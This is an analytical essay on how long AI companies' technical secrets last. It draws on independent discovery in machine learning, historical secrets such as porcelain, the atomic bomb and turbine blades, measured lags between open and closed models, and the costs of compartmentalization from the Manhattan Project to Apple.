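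The lists of multiple discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they therefore show that multiple discovery can happen but not how often it does.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same idea. A 2016 post on the patent blog IPBiz, *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?*, objected that the simultaneous inventors Lemley cites often didn't have the same invention. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray but hadn't yet built a working telephone.

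Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, avoided the first problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting from a general list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found a second plausible description or serious attempt for 105 of them. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, somebody else succeeded or nearly did. Some cases were hard to judge. He counted a 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time, but excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber because Hancock had first examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

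Ordinary research produces far fewer duplicates. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which 63 percent of scientists said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the rate would be about 2.5 percent per project. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, which makes duplicated work visible. About 2.9 percent of proteins there had more than one independent discoverer.

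Importance probably explains most of the difference between 3 percent and 38 percent. The most popular group of proteins in that database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. An algorithmic secret worth stealing is presumably more like Potter's inventions than like the average paper, as long as rivals can see in advance that the problem matters.

### Coincidences in machine learning

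In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and can then generate new examples. Three DeepMind researchers posted essentially the same method 27 days later. Kingma and Welling wrote in a later version of their paper that DeepMind had developed its work independently.

In November 2016, two teams posted the same method for training networks that have to choose among discrete options, one day apart. One team called it Gumbel-Softmax and the other called it the Concrete distribution, and the Gumbel-Softmax paper credits the other team with an independent discovery. In September and October 2022, three teams published closely related ways of training a model to turn random noise into data along a direct path, all within a month.

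Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, is a less certain case of independent discovery. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, November 2022) introduced Google's version and reported a speedup of two to three times on one model. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, February 2023) presented DeepMind's version and reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion parameters. The two methods share a specific feature, a way to accept or reject the drafted words so that the output follows the large model's own probabilities. But DeepMind's team had about two months to read Google's paper, and Alphabet owned both groups, so the dates alone can't establish that they worked independently.

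Once a method is public, researchers who haven't finished their own version generally use the published one. Slow rediscoveries are therefore rare in the record, and the short gaps don't show that rediscovery would usually take weeks.

### Attempts to count

The one systematic count for machine learning found almost no duplicates. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) searched 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. It looked for pairs of papers whose influence on later work is nearly identical, a method that *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) had applied to other sciences, including physics.

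Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. Huang started with 483,809 candidate pairs of papers from the same year and kept only those with different authors, at least three citations each and a recognizable topic. That left 162 pairs, and the two papers shared a topic in only four of them. One of the four was among the 80 closest matches and passed Huang's final check.

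The final check makes that conclusion doubtful, because it rejects any pair in which one paper cites the other. Researchers who learn of a paper with the same idea before publishing their own usually cite it. Gumbel-Softmax and the Concrete distribution, which both appeared at ICLR in 2017, would fail for this reason. The pair that passed is a method for judging whether objects will fit together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, which don't sound like the same discovery.

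Huang's explanation is more useful than the count. Machine-learning researchers post their papers online months before a conference, so someone halfway to the same idea reads about it and builds on it instead. But rivals who don't know that a company has solved a problem will keep working on it, so they may rediscover secret methods more often than published ones.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found that papers increasingly repeat one another. They compared papers from eight fields, including machine learning, with a fixed-size sample of work from the previous five years. For 2025, they found 139 pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point, up from about 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. They think AI writing tools may have contributed. The later authors could have read the earlier papers, so the study measures repetition rather than independent discovery,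 but it suggests that researchers' ideas are becoming more alike.

### Why rivals converge, and what they miss

Lemley's explanations for simultaneous invention apply well to AI. In his account, inventors respond to the same demand, and they all gain new options at once when an input becomes cheaper. In 2022, every company with a very large language model had the same problem of slow text generation. The companies also use the same kinds of chips and similar software, and they test their models on many of the same benchmarks, so they see the same weaknesses.

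Rivals are less likely to find the same ideas when they share less of their research. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientific journals took more than a year to reach enemy countries. The topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialties during the Cold War. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. AI companies that publish less should drift apart too, though probably not nearly as far, because their researchers still change jobs and talk to each other.

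Rivals sometimes all miss a valuable idea for a while, even when they have the same information. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, not on more training text. Microsoft and Nvidia were still building that way in late 2021, when they announced a model with 530 billion parameters. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better ratio of model size to training text, which it had found by training more than 400 models. Another company may have known earlier and kept quiet, but the public record suggests that no one noticed the better ratio for two years. Few companies could have afforded the experiments, and the existing advice gave them little reason to try.

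No rival is known to have invented the transformer independently, but that is weak evidence that it was hard to find. Once Google had published it, nobody had any reason to invent it again.

### A simple model

Suppose $k$ rivals each have a constant chance of finding an idea, at a rate of $r$ per year, and that they work independently. The probability that none of them has found it after $t$ years is

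$$P(t) = e^{-krt}.$$

The median wait, the time by which there is an even chance that somebody has found it, is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{kr}.$$

With five rivals and $r = 0.2$, each rival alone would take five years on average to find the idea, but the first of the five would find it after one year on average. The chance that none has found it after one year is $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, and the median time to the first discovery is about eight months.

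These rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them for AI secrets. They are much higher than the 10 percent a year that Clancy takes as a possible figure for an important scientific idea, counting all potential discoverers together, which would make the median wait more than six years. The leading AI companies put far more people and money into a narrow set of problems than most scientific fields do, so a higher rate is reasonable, but these guesses could easily be several times too high or too low.

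The assumptions matter as much as the rates. Hints make rediscovery faster. If the owner releases a product after six months and rivals can tell from it that the idea works, as OpenAI's rivals could with o1, their rates of rediscovery might triple. The chance that the secret lasts a full year would then fall from 37 to 14 percent.

Correlated effort usually makes a secret last longer. Five companies that always try the same things at the same time are no more likely than one company to find an idea none of them is looking for. If they act as a single searcher with a discovery rate of 0.2 per year, the secret has an 82 percent chance of lasting a year.

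A more realistic version assumes that some ideas are obvious to everyone in the field and others are not. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports a pattern like this in four collections of multiple discoveries. If every idea were equally easy to find, the number of discoverers per idea would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large numbers are extremely rare. In these collections, a few ideas had far more discoverers than that distribution predicts. Suppose half of a company's secrets are obvious, with a rate of 0.38 for each of five rivals, and half are obscure, with a rate of 0.02. The average rate is still 0.2, but more secrets last a long time than if they all had that rate.

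| Assumption | Chance that no rival has it after one year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent rivals, $r = 0.2$ | 37% | 8 months |
| Same, but a hint triples the rates after six months | 14% | 7 months |
| Half of secrets obvious, half obscure | 53% | 14 months |
| Five rivals who act as one | 82% | 3.5 years |

If the rates still add up to one, unequal compute leaves the first row unchanged but affects who finds the idea. Suppose one large rival has a rate of 0.8 and four small ones have 0.05 each. After a year, the large rival has a 55 percent chance of having the idea and each small one about 5 percent. The small ones may go without it for years unless the large rival publishes its methods. A company mainly worried about a developer short of chips can therefore expect its secrets to last considerably longer against that developer than against the competitor with the most compute.

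### What protection can buy

Even perfect security lasts only until a rival finds the idea independently. Suppose that leaks would give the idea to a rival at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. The owner's average time alone with the idea is then

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + kr}.$$

If leaks and independent discovery by rivals each occur at a rate of one per year, the owner keeps the idea exclusive for six months on average, and stopping every leak would extend that to twelve. With the same leak rate, stopping every leak adds only about two and a half weeks for an obvious idea that rivals find at a combined rate of four per year. For an obscure idea that they find at a combined rate of 0.1 per year, it extends the average from 11 months to 10 years, though something better would probably replace the idea long before then.

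A company should therefore protect most carefully the ideas that its rivals are unlikely to be looking for. It can't be certain which those are, but how an idea was found and how long it has gone unmatched are both clues. Lemley noted that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. A method found through a bug is probably safer from rediscovery than one that followed naturally from last year's papers. In the half-and-half example, a secret that has gone unmatched for a year has an 86 percent chance of being one of the obscure ones, so an old secret that still works and that no rival seems to have may deserve more protection than a new one.

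A company usually can't tell when a rival has found the same idea. If its rivals also keep it secret, the company may spend years guarding a method that all of them already use.

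## How long do technological secrets last?

The rates in the rediscovery model were guesses, but historians can date the end of many older secrets, and the dates vary enormously.

### Porcelain and silk

Chinese potters were making true porcelain by about the seventh century, and no European matched it until 1708. Merchants shipped porcelain west for centuries, so Europeans had plenty of samples, but they couldn't tell from a finished cup that the potter had mixed a white clay, kaolin, with a feldspar-rich rock and fired it at around 1,300 °C. Workshops in 16th-century Florence tried adding glass and got a softer imitation.

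Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom the ruler of Saxony had locked up to make gold, and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus found a working recipe for porcelain in 1708. Saxony opened a factory in a castle at Meissen two years later. A rival in Vienna soon hired one of its decorators, who didn't know enough, and then in 1719 a kiln master who did. The secret had lasted eleven years in Saxony, compared with about a thousand in China, where potters worked far from anyone who knew which of them to hire.

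The secret of making silk lasted longer still, although Korea and Japan were raising silkworms centuries before Europe was. The Byzantine emperor Justinian got his first silkworm eggs in about 552. The historian Procopius, who was alive at the time, wrote that monks smuggled them out of Asia. A description of silk-making would have been little use to Justinian without live eggs, mulberry leaves and people who knew how to raise the worms.

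### Two bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet intelligence had the design before the American test, so the secret did not last the four years between the two tests. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave a courier a detailed description in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information, so the Soviets could check one source against another. Their first bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

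The Soviet Union spent most of the four years getting plutonium. It had found very little of the uranium ore it needed, and it had to build reactors to turn uranium into plutonium and a plant to separate the plutonium out. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year. Historians mostly credit espionage with saving one or two years. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

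American officials had expected a longer lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had guessed that the Soviets might need twenty years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because nobody is known to have stolen the working design. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. The United States tested the principle in November 1952. Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets about an earlier design, but it didn't work, and he was in prison by 1951. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, reached the same principle in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Historians have argued over whether fallout from the American test gave them clues, and the physicists denied that it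 did.

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American fission bomb, whose design it had stolen, and three to match the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which it apparently developed without stealing the design. By 1952, when the United States first tested a two-stage bomb, the Soviet Union already had the reactors, the ore and several years of practice. Other countries took longer, with Britain testing one in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. French designers later said that by 1967 they had the right idea among several, and that they learned which one to pursue from a British scientist's hint.

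### Turbine blades

Some know-how stays with a few companies for decades after the basic idea becomes public. The blades just behind a jet engine's combustion chamber sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and stress it slowly stretches and cracks where they meet. Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, therefore learned to cast each blade as a single crystal. The foundry pours a nickel alloy into a ceramic mold and slowly draws the mold out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A corkscrew-shaped passage near the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A ceramic core, which the foundry later dissolves, leaves channels for cooling air.

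Pratt & Whitney patented single-crystal parts in 1970, and airliners were flying with single-crystal turbine blades by the early 1980s. The patent expired long ago and anyone can read it, but only a handful of companies, mostly American and European, make such blades for the best engines. China has spent heavily on engines, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. Outsiders lack the exact alloy treatment, furnace settings and inspection methods that keep most castings from being scrapped, and the years of engine tests that show whether a blade will last.

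| Technology | First holder | First match | Gap | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcelain | China, 600s | Saxony, 1708 | About 1,000 years | Rediscovery |
| Porcelain | Saxony, 1708 | Vienna, 1719 | 11 years | Hired workers |
| Atomic bomb | US, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Spies and new factories |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years | Rediscovery |
| Single-crystal blades | US, early 1980s | A few companies since | 40 years for most countries | Still out of reach for most |

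Making porcelain took physical skill, which protected the secret until a skilled worker moved. The need for specialized equipment gave the United States more time with the atomic bomb than secrecy did, and it accounts for much of the lead in turbine blades. Limiting how many people knew a secret helped least in these cases. Very few people understood the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviets still invented it themselves. The Manhattan Project's strict compartments didn't stop Fuchs from leaking the atomic bomb's design, because he needed the design for his work.

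For AI, the closest thing to the plutonium plants is compute, which a thief can't carry off with the recipe.

### What ordinary companies report

Famous cases are a bad sample of technological secrets. People remember silk because China kept it secret for so long, but historians had little reason to write about a dye recipe that a neighbor copied within a year. The sample also misses most secrets that died with their owners and all those that are still safe today. Surveys of ordinary companies are therefore a better guide to how long a typical secret lasts.

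The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Since development often takes several years, a rival could hear about a project well before it was finished. Firms could only report the leaks they knew about, so the true times may have been shorter.

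A company that knows how a product works still has much to do before it can make it. A 1981 study of 48 new products by Mansfield and two colleagues found that copying one took about 70 percent as long as developing it and cost about 65 percent as much. Citations suggest a slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one company's work cited another's was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time it takes to do the new work, because a citation appears only after somebody has used the idea and published the result.

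Companies nonetheless think secrecy works fairly well. In a 1980s survey by researchers at Yale, about 650 research managers rated ways of protecting an invention on a seven-point scale. For new processes, secrecy averaged 4.3, above patents at 3.5 but below being first at 5.1. For new products, which a competitor can buy and take apart, secrecy fell to 3.6. A Carnegie Mellon survey of nearly 1,500 American industrial laboratories in 1994 was more favorable to secrecy. Managers said it had been effective for about half of both their product and process innovations, compared with 35 and 23 percent, respectively, for patents.

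The two kinds of survey are consistent if a year or so of secrecy is usually worth having. Most AI training methods are processes in this sense, since customers see the model but not how the company made it.

### How far behind are AI rivals?

AI has no equivalent of Mansfield's survey, so researchers measure how long other developers take to match a model's test scores, which is easier. Most compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most leading open models are Chinese, so the lag for open models is nearly the same as the lag for Chinese models.

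*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months for 2023 to 2025. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

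The answer depends heavily on which tests are used to compare models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. It scored 90 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private software test that CAISI had built, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

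*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Its method comes closest to timing a capability from first appearance to first match. For every five-point step on a benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open model doing so. The gap between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, for example, was 4.3 months. In 2026, the gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure is likely more accurate, because developers of open models probably train on public test questions or tune their models to them. It may be slightly too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups sometimes make the models perform worse.

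The lag is similar for hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best open model of June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for a newer open model.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
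| Raschka | Best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, early 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed, hacking | 6–7 months |

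It's unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. *How far behind are open models* found that it had widened since R1 came out in January 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that it is shrinking. It found that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task they can finish, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, which seems unlikely given the other results.

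These averages can't include abilities that nobody has matched yet. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported tests of US models, Kimi K3 and an earlier Kimi model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code they like. The best US models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none, so the time needed to match that ability was not yet known.

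### Why a lag doesn't measure secrecy

The time a rival takes to catch up can be a misleading measure of how long a secret lasted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the design had leaked to it before the first American test. In AI, the lag between developers also depends on differences in compute, staff, data and release dates, as well as on how long a method stayed secret.

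A little algebra shows how much compute alone can matter. Suppose every developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Now suppose a follower has $1/k$ of the leader's compute and learns each new method $s$ years late. Its effective compute is lower by a factor of $k \times 3^s$, and its lag in years is the time the leader took to grow by that much:

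$$L = \frac{\ln k + s \ln 3}{\ln 15}.$$

With a tenth of the leader's compute and no secrecy ($k = 10$, $s = 0$), the follower is still about ten months behind. With equal compute, a method that stays secret for a year produces a lag of only about five months, because the follower keeps up in compute. The table shows how late methods must reach the follower to produce a measured lag.

| Follower's compute | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
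|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 10 months late | 20 months late |
| Half | 2 months late | 12 months late |
| A third | Compute alone implies 5 months | 8 months late |
| A tenth | Compute alone implies 10 months | Compute alone implies 10 months |

The same four-month lag could thus occur whether methods stay secret for ten months or leak at once. Real followers have done better than the bottom row allows. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the combined index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Aaron Scher estimated that the compute needed to catch up falls 60-fold per year, but even at that rate it would have fallen only about sevenfold between the two models.

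Something else must have helped Moonshot, perhaps distillation, tuning to the tests, or good methods, either its own or stolen. Toner warned the Senate against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese companies rely only on theft. Private methods also do not explain most of the difference between developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores across all the models they studied to lasting differences between developers, and some of those differences are not secrets.

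*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between two countries and separates the follower's own progress from what it gains as the leader's methods spread. The follower starts six months behind, and the spread of methods closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. That fraction is the part secrecy could change, and no one has a good estimate of it.

Release dates also distort the measured lag. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's score almost never equals a leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the lag comes out too short if the follower is compared with the next model above it, and too long if it is compared with the next one below. Epoch AI's estimate of four months becomes six if the open model has to beat the closed one instead of coming within the margin of error. Epoch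 AI also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, which makes the true gap larger than it looks.

A better measure would be the date a method first left the company, but few such dates are public. GPT-4 is one of the few models with such a date. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, and by June 2023 people at rival companies were repeating the rumor that it was a mixture-of-experts model. If the rumor was right, OpenAI kept that design choice secret for at least ten months, close to Mansfield's figure for ordinary companies. Rivals took longer to match the model itself. Anthropic released a comparable model in March 2024, and Meta released the first comparable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, that July, 13 months after the rumor.

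## What did compartmentalization protect, and what did it cost, in earlier programs?

A company can keep its methods secret for longer by telling fewer people about them. Compartmentalization does this systematically. Managers divide a secret into parts and show each person only the part their job requires, so one leak reveals only part of it. The US government used this approach on a huge scale to build the atomic bomb.

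### Groves's rules

In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and by 1940 a committee was persuading most of them to stop. When the Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, General Groves extended secrecy to nearly every activity.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees were allowed only the information their work required. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Officials also divided the blueprints for the production plants so that nobody would see much of the whole. They had suppliers make equipment parts in one place and assemble them in another, and they spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

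Groves thought compartmentalization made people work better as well as keeping them quiet. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) quotes him saying that it made them "stick to their knitting" instead of indulging their curiosity.

Most workers on the Manhattan Project never learned what they were making. About half a million people worked on it at some point, many of them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the explosive uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. An operator could keep a needle in the right part of a dial without knowing why.

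The scientists found compartmentalization much harder. In June 1943 Groves agreed with J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, on what the two laboratories could tell each other. They named the people who could talk and ruled out whole subjects, including production reactors and schedules. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago.

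Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, had already resigned after about a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". The physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because the people who held the two halves of an important idea about uranium-235 could not talk to each other. That is one angry participant's estimate, and it can't be verified. But Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, and Compton also worried that the rules were too tight, and both were less inclined than Szilard to fight the Army.

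### The weekly talks at Los Alamos

Groves wanted the same separation inside Los Alamos. But in May 1943 Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about the whole laboratory's work. The historian Robert Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Groves called the meetings a major security hazard, and Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret. Groves gave in for the sake of morale, but he banned discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules.

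In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of how knowing the purpose of the work could improve it. The Army had assigned some technically gifted young soldiers to run calculations on punched-card machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain. They then began inventing better methods and working nights. The group solved nine problems in the next three months, compared with three problems in the previous nine months. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had become absorbed in tinkering with the machines, so the explanation can't account for all of the speedup.

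### Green water at Oak Ridge

Feynman's account of Oak Ridge is more alarming. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and the Oak Ridge staff kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos, but he went anyway. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the uranium the same way once they had purified it, and they said they would.

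The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. Feynman put the dangerous amount in water at about a hundredth of the amount in a bomb. A chain reaction in one of the plant's tanks could have killed the people standing near it, though it would not have caused widespread destruction.

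When Feynman arrived to explain the remedy, he found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Staff had stacked boxes of uranium in one room without considering the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted him to give the plant safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the new plant.

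Feynman told this story about thirty years later, in a talk full of jokes about the Army, so he probably embellished the dialogue. But the physics is sound, and compartmentalization produces exactly this kind of mistake. The Army's officials knew one correct fact about uranium and didn't know that they needed another. The people who could have told them worked at a different site and didn't know what Oak Ridge was doing with its tanks.

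### What the spies could see

The same rules did limit what some spies could pass on. Soviet agents recruited employees at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories. American investigators identified these employees during the war, and the laboratories dismissed them. They had handed over real technical information, but it concerned their own laboratories' work, while the complete design of the bomb was at Los Alamos.

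| Spies | What they worked on | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley employees | Research at one laboratory | Investigators identified them from 1943 |
| Chicago employees | Research at one laboratory | The FBI uncovered the operation in April 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machine shop at Los Alamos | The FBI caught him in 1950 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Design of the plutonium bomb | He confessed in 1950 |
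| Theodore Hall | Physics experiments at Los Alamos | The FBI suspected him, but prosecutors never charged him |
| Oscar Seborer | Technical work at Los Alamos | The FBI learned of him in 1955, after he had left for the Soviet bloc |

Groves's security staff tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the spy Fuchs almost certainly provided the most useful information, because he had helped develop the bomb and knew as much about it as anyone.

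Hall may well have learned more because of the open atmosphere of Oppenheimer's colloquium, but Fuchs needed the design for his work, so Groves could have kept it from him only by turning him away. Groves was not strict about clearances when he needed someone. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance despite Oppenheimer's past links to Communists and an Army counterintelligence officer's advice that he might still be connected with the party. Groves wrote that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

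The Soviets also used compartments, but one damaging lapse was having Fuchs and Greenglass pass documents to the same courier, Harry Gold. Gold told the FBI everything once it caught him. Hall had a different courier, so Gold's testimony was useless against him. That compartment held because Hall and Gold, unlike physicists designing a bomb, had no reason to work together.

### Codewords and system administrators

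The American government turned these wartime arrangements into a permanent system with three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials investigate people before clearing them for a level, but even cleared people need a reason to see a particular document.

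Agencies further restrict the most sensitive intelligence as sensitive compartmented information. They mark each compartment with a codeword, such as the wartime "Ultra" for decrypted German messages, and admit people to each one separately, so two officers with the same Top Secret clearance may be unable to discuss their work with each other. Special access programs similarly limit information about weapons and operations to people on a list, and the government sometimes does not publicly acknowledge that a program exists. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988.

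All this depends on a very large number of people being trustworthy. In 2012 about 4.9 million Americans held a clearance or were eligible for one, about 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level. One of those 1.4 million, Edward Snowden, worked for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) office in Hawaii, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents about the agency's surveillance programs.

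Snowden did not need to belong to all the programs he exposed. He had been a system administrator, a job that often gives people access to files they have no reason to read. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he says he had also built a tool that collected documents from across the agencies' networks so that colleagues could find what was relevant to them in one place. He says nearly all the documents he disclosed came to him through that tool. After the disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that certain sensitive actions would require two people and that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent.

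Feynman had come across the same problem with paper records. After the war, the Los Alamos documents sat in a vault with armed guards outside. The man who decided which ones to declassify got tired of walking to the vault, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office. When Feynman wanted a report, he guessed the combination, which was the first six digits of the mathematical constant *e* and the same for all nine cabinets. People who need to combine information tend to collect it somewhere convenient, and compartments then protect much less than they appear to on an organization chart.

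### Apple

Companies can't investigate their staff as governments do, but some have copied their compartments. Adam Lashinsky's book *Inside Apple* (2012) describes employees who could not discuss a project until managers had formally "disclosed" them on it, and who noticed new projects when carpenters installed walls and locked doors. Fred Vogelstein reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2013 that while Apple was developing the first iPhone, electronics engineers could not see the phone's real software and tested their hardware with substitute code, and software engineers tested their work on simulated hardware.

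Apple's compartmentalization kept the iPhone a surprise. When Apple showed the phone in January 2007, Google's Android team, which was building a phone with a keyboard, had to rethink its plans. But the launch revealed the main ideas to everyone, and the first Android phone went on sale less than two years later. Compartmentalization suits a company that only needs to keep a secret until launch.

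Apple's secrecy rules suited its AI research much less well. For years Apple let its researchers publish almost nothing, and in 2015 Bloomberg reported that academics thought this was hurting its recruitment. In December 2016 Apple's new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that staff could publish. Apple evidently decided that failing to attract good researchers would hurt it more than revealing some of their work. But it could still choose which papers to release, so we can infer little from the decision about its most valuable methods.

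### Measuring the cost to research

Three studies give better evidence than individual stories do of how much secrecy slows research on average. Each compares researchers who lost access to knowledge with similar researchers who didn't.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime American program that let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Officials lifted nearly all the orders on the same day in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months.

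Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field. As a check, he also looked at 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret. After adjusting for how other patents from the same years were cited, he found that among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years later, after which the gap faded. So the secrecy seems to have prevented a few years of follow-on work without the ideas themselves being lost.

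Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and some of the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms without a government customer reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents, which Gross can't distinguish from doing less research. The comparison is also imperfect because the citation records begin only in 1947 and officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy.

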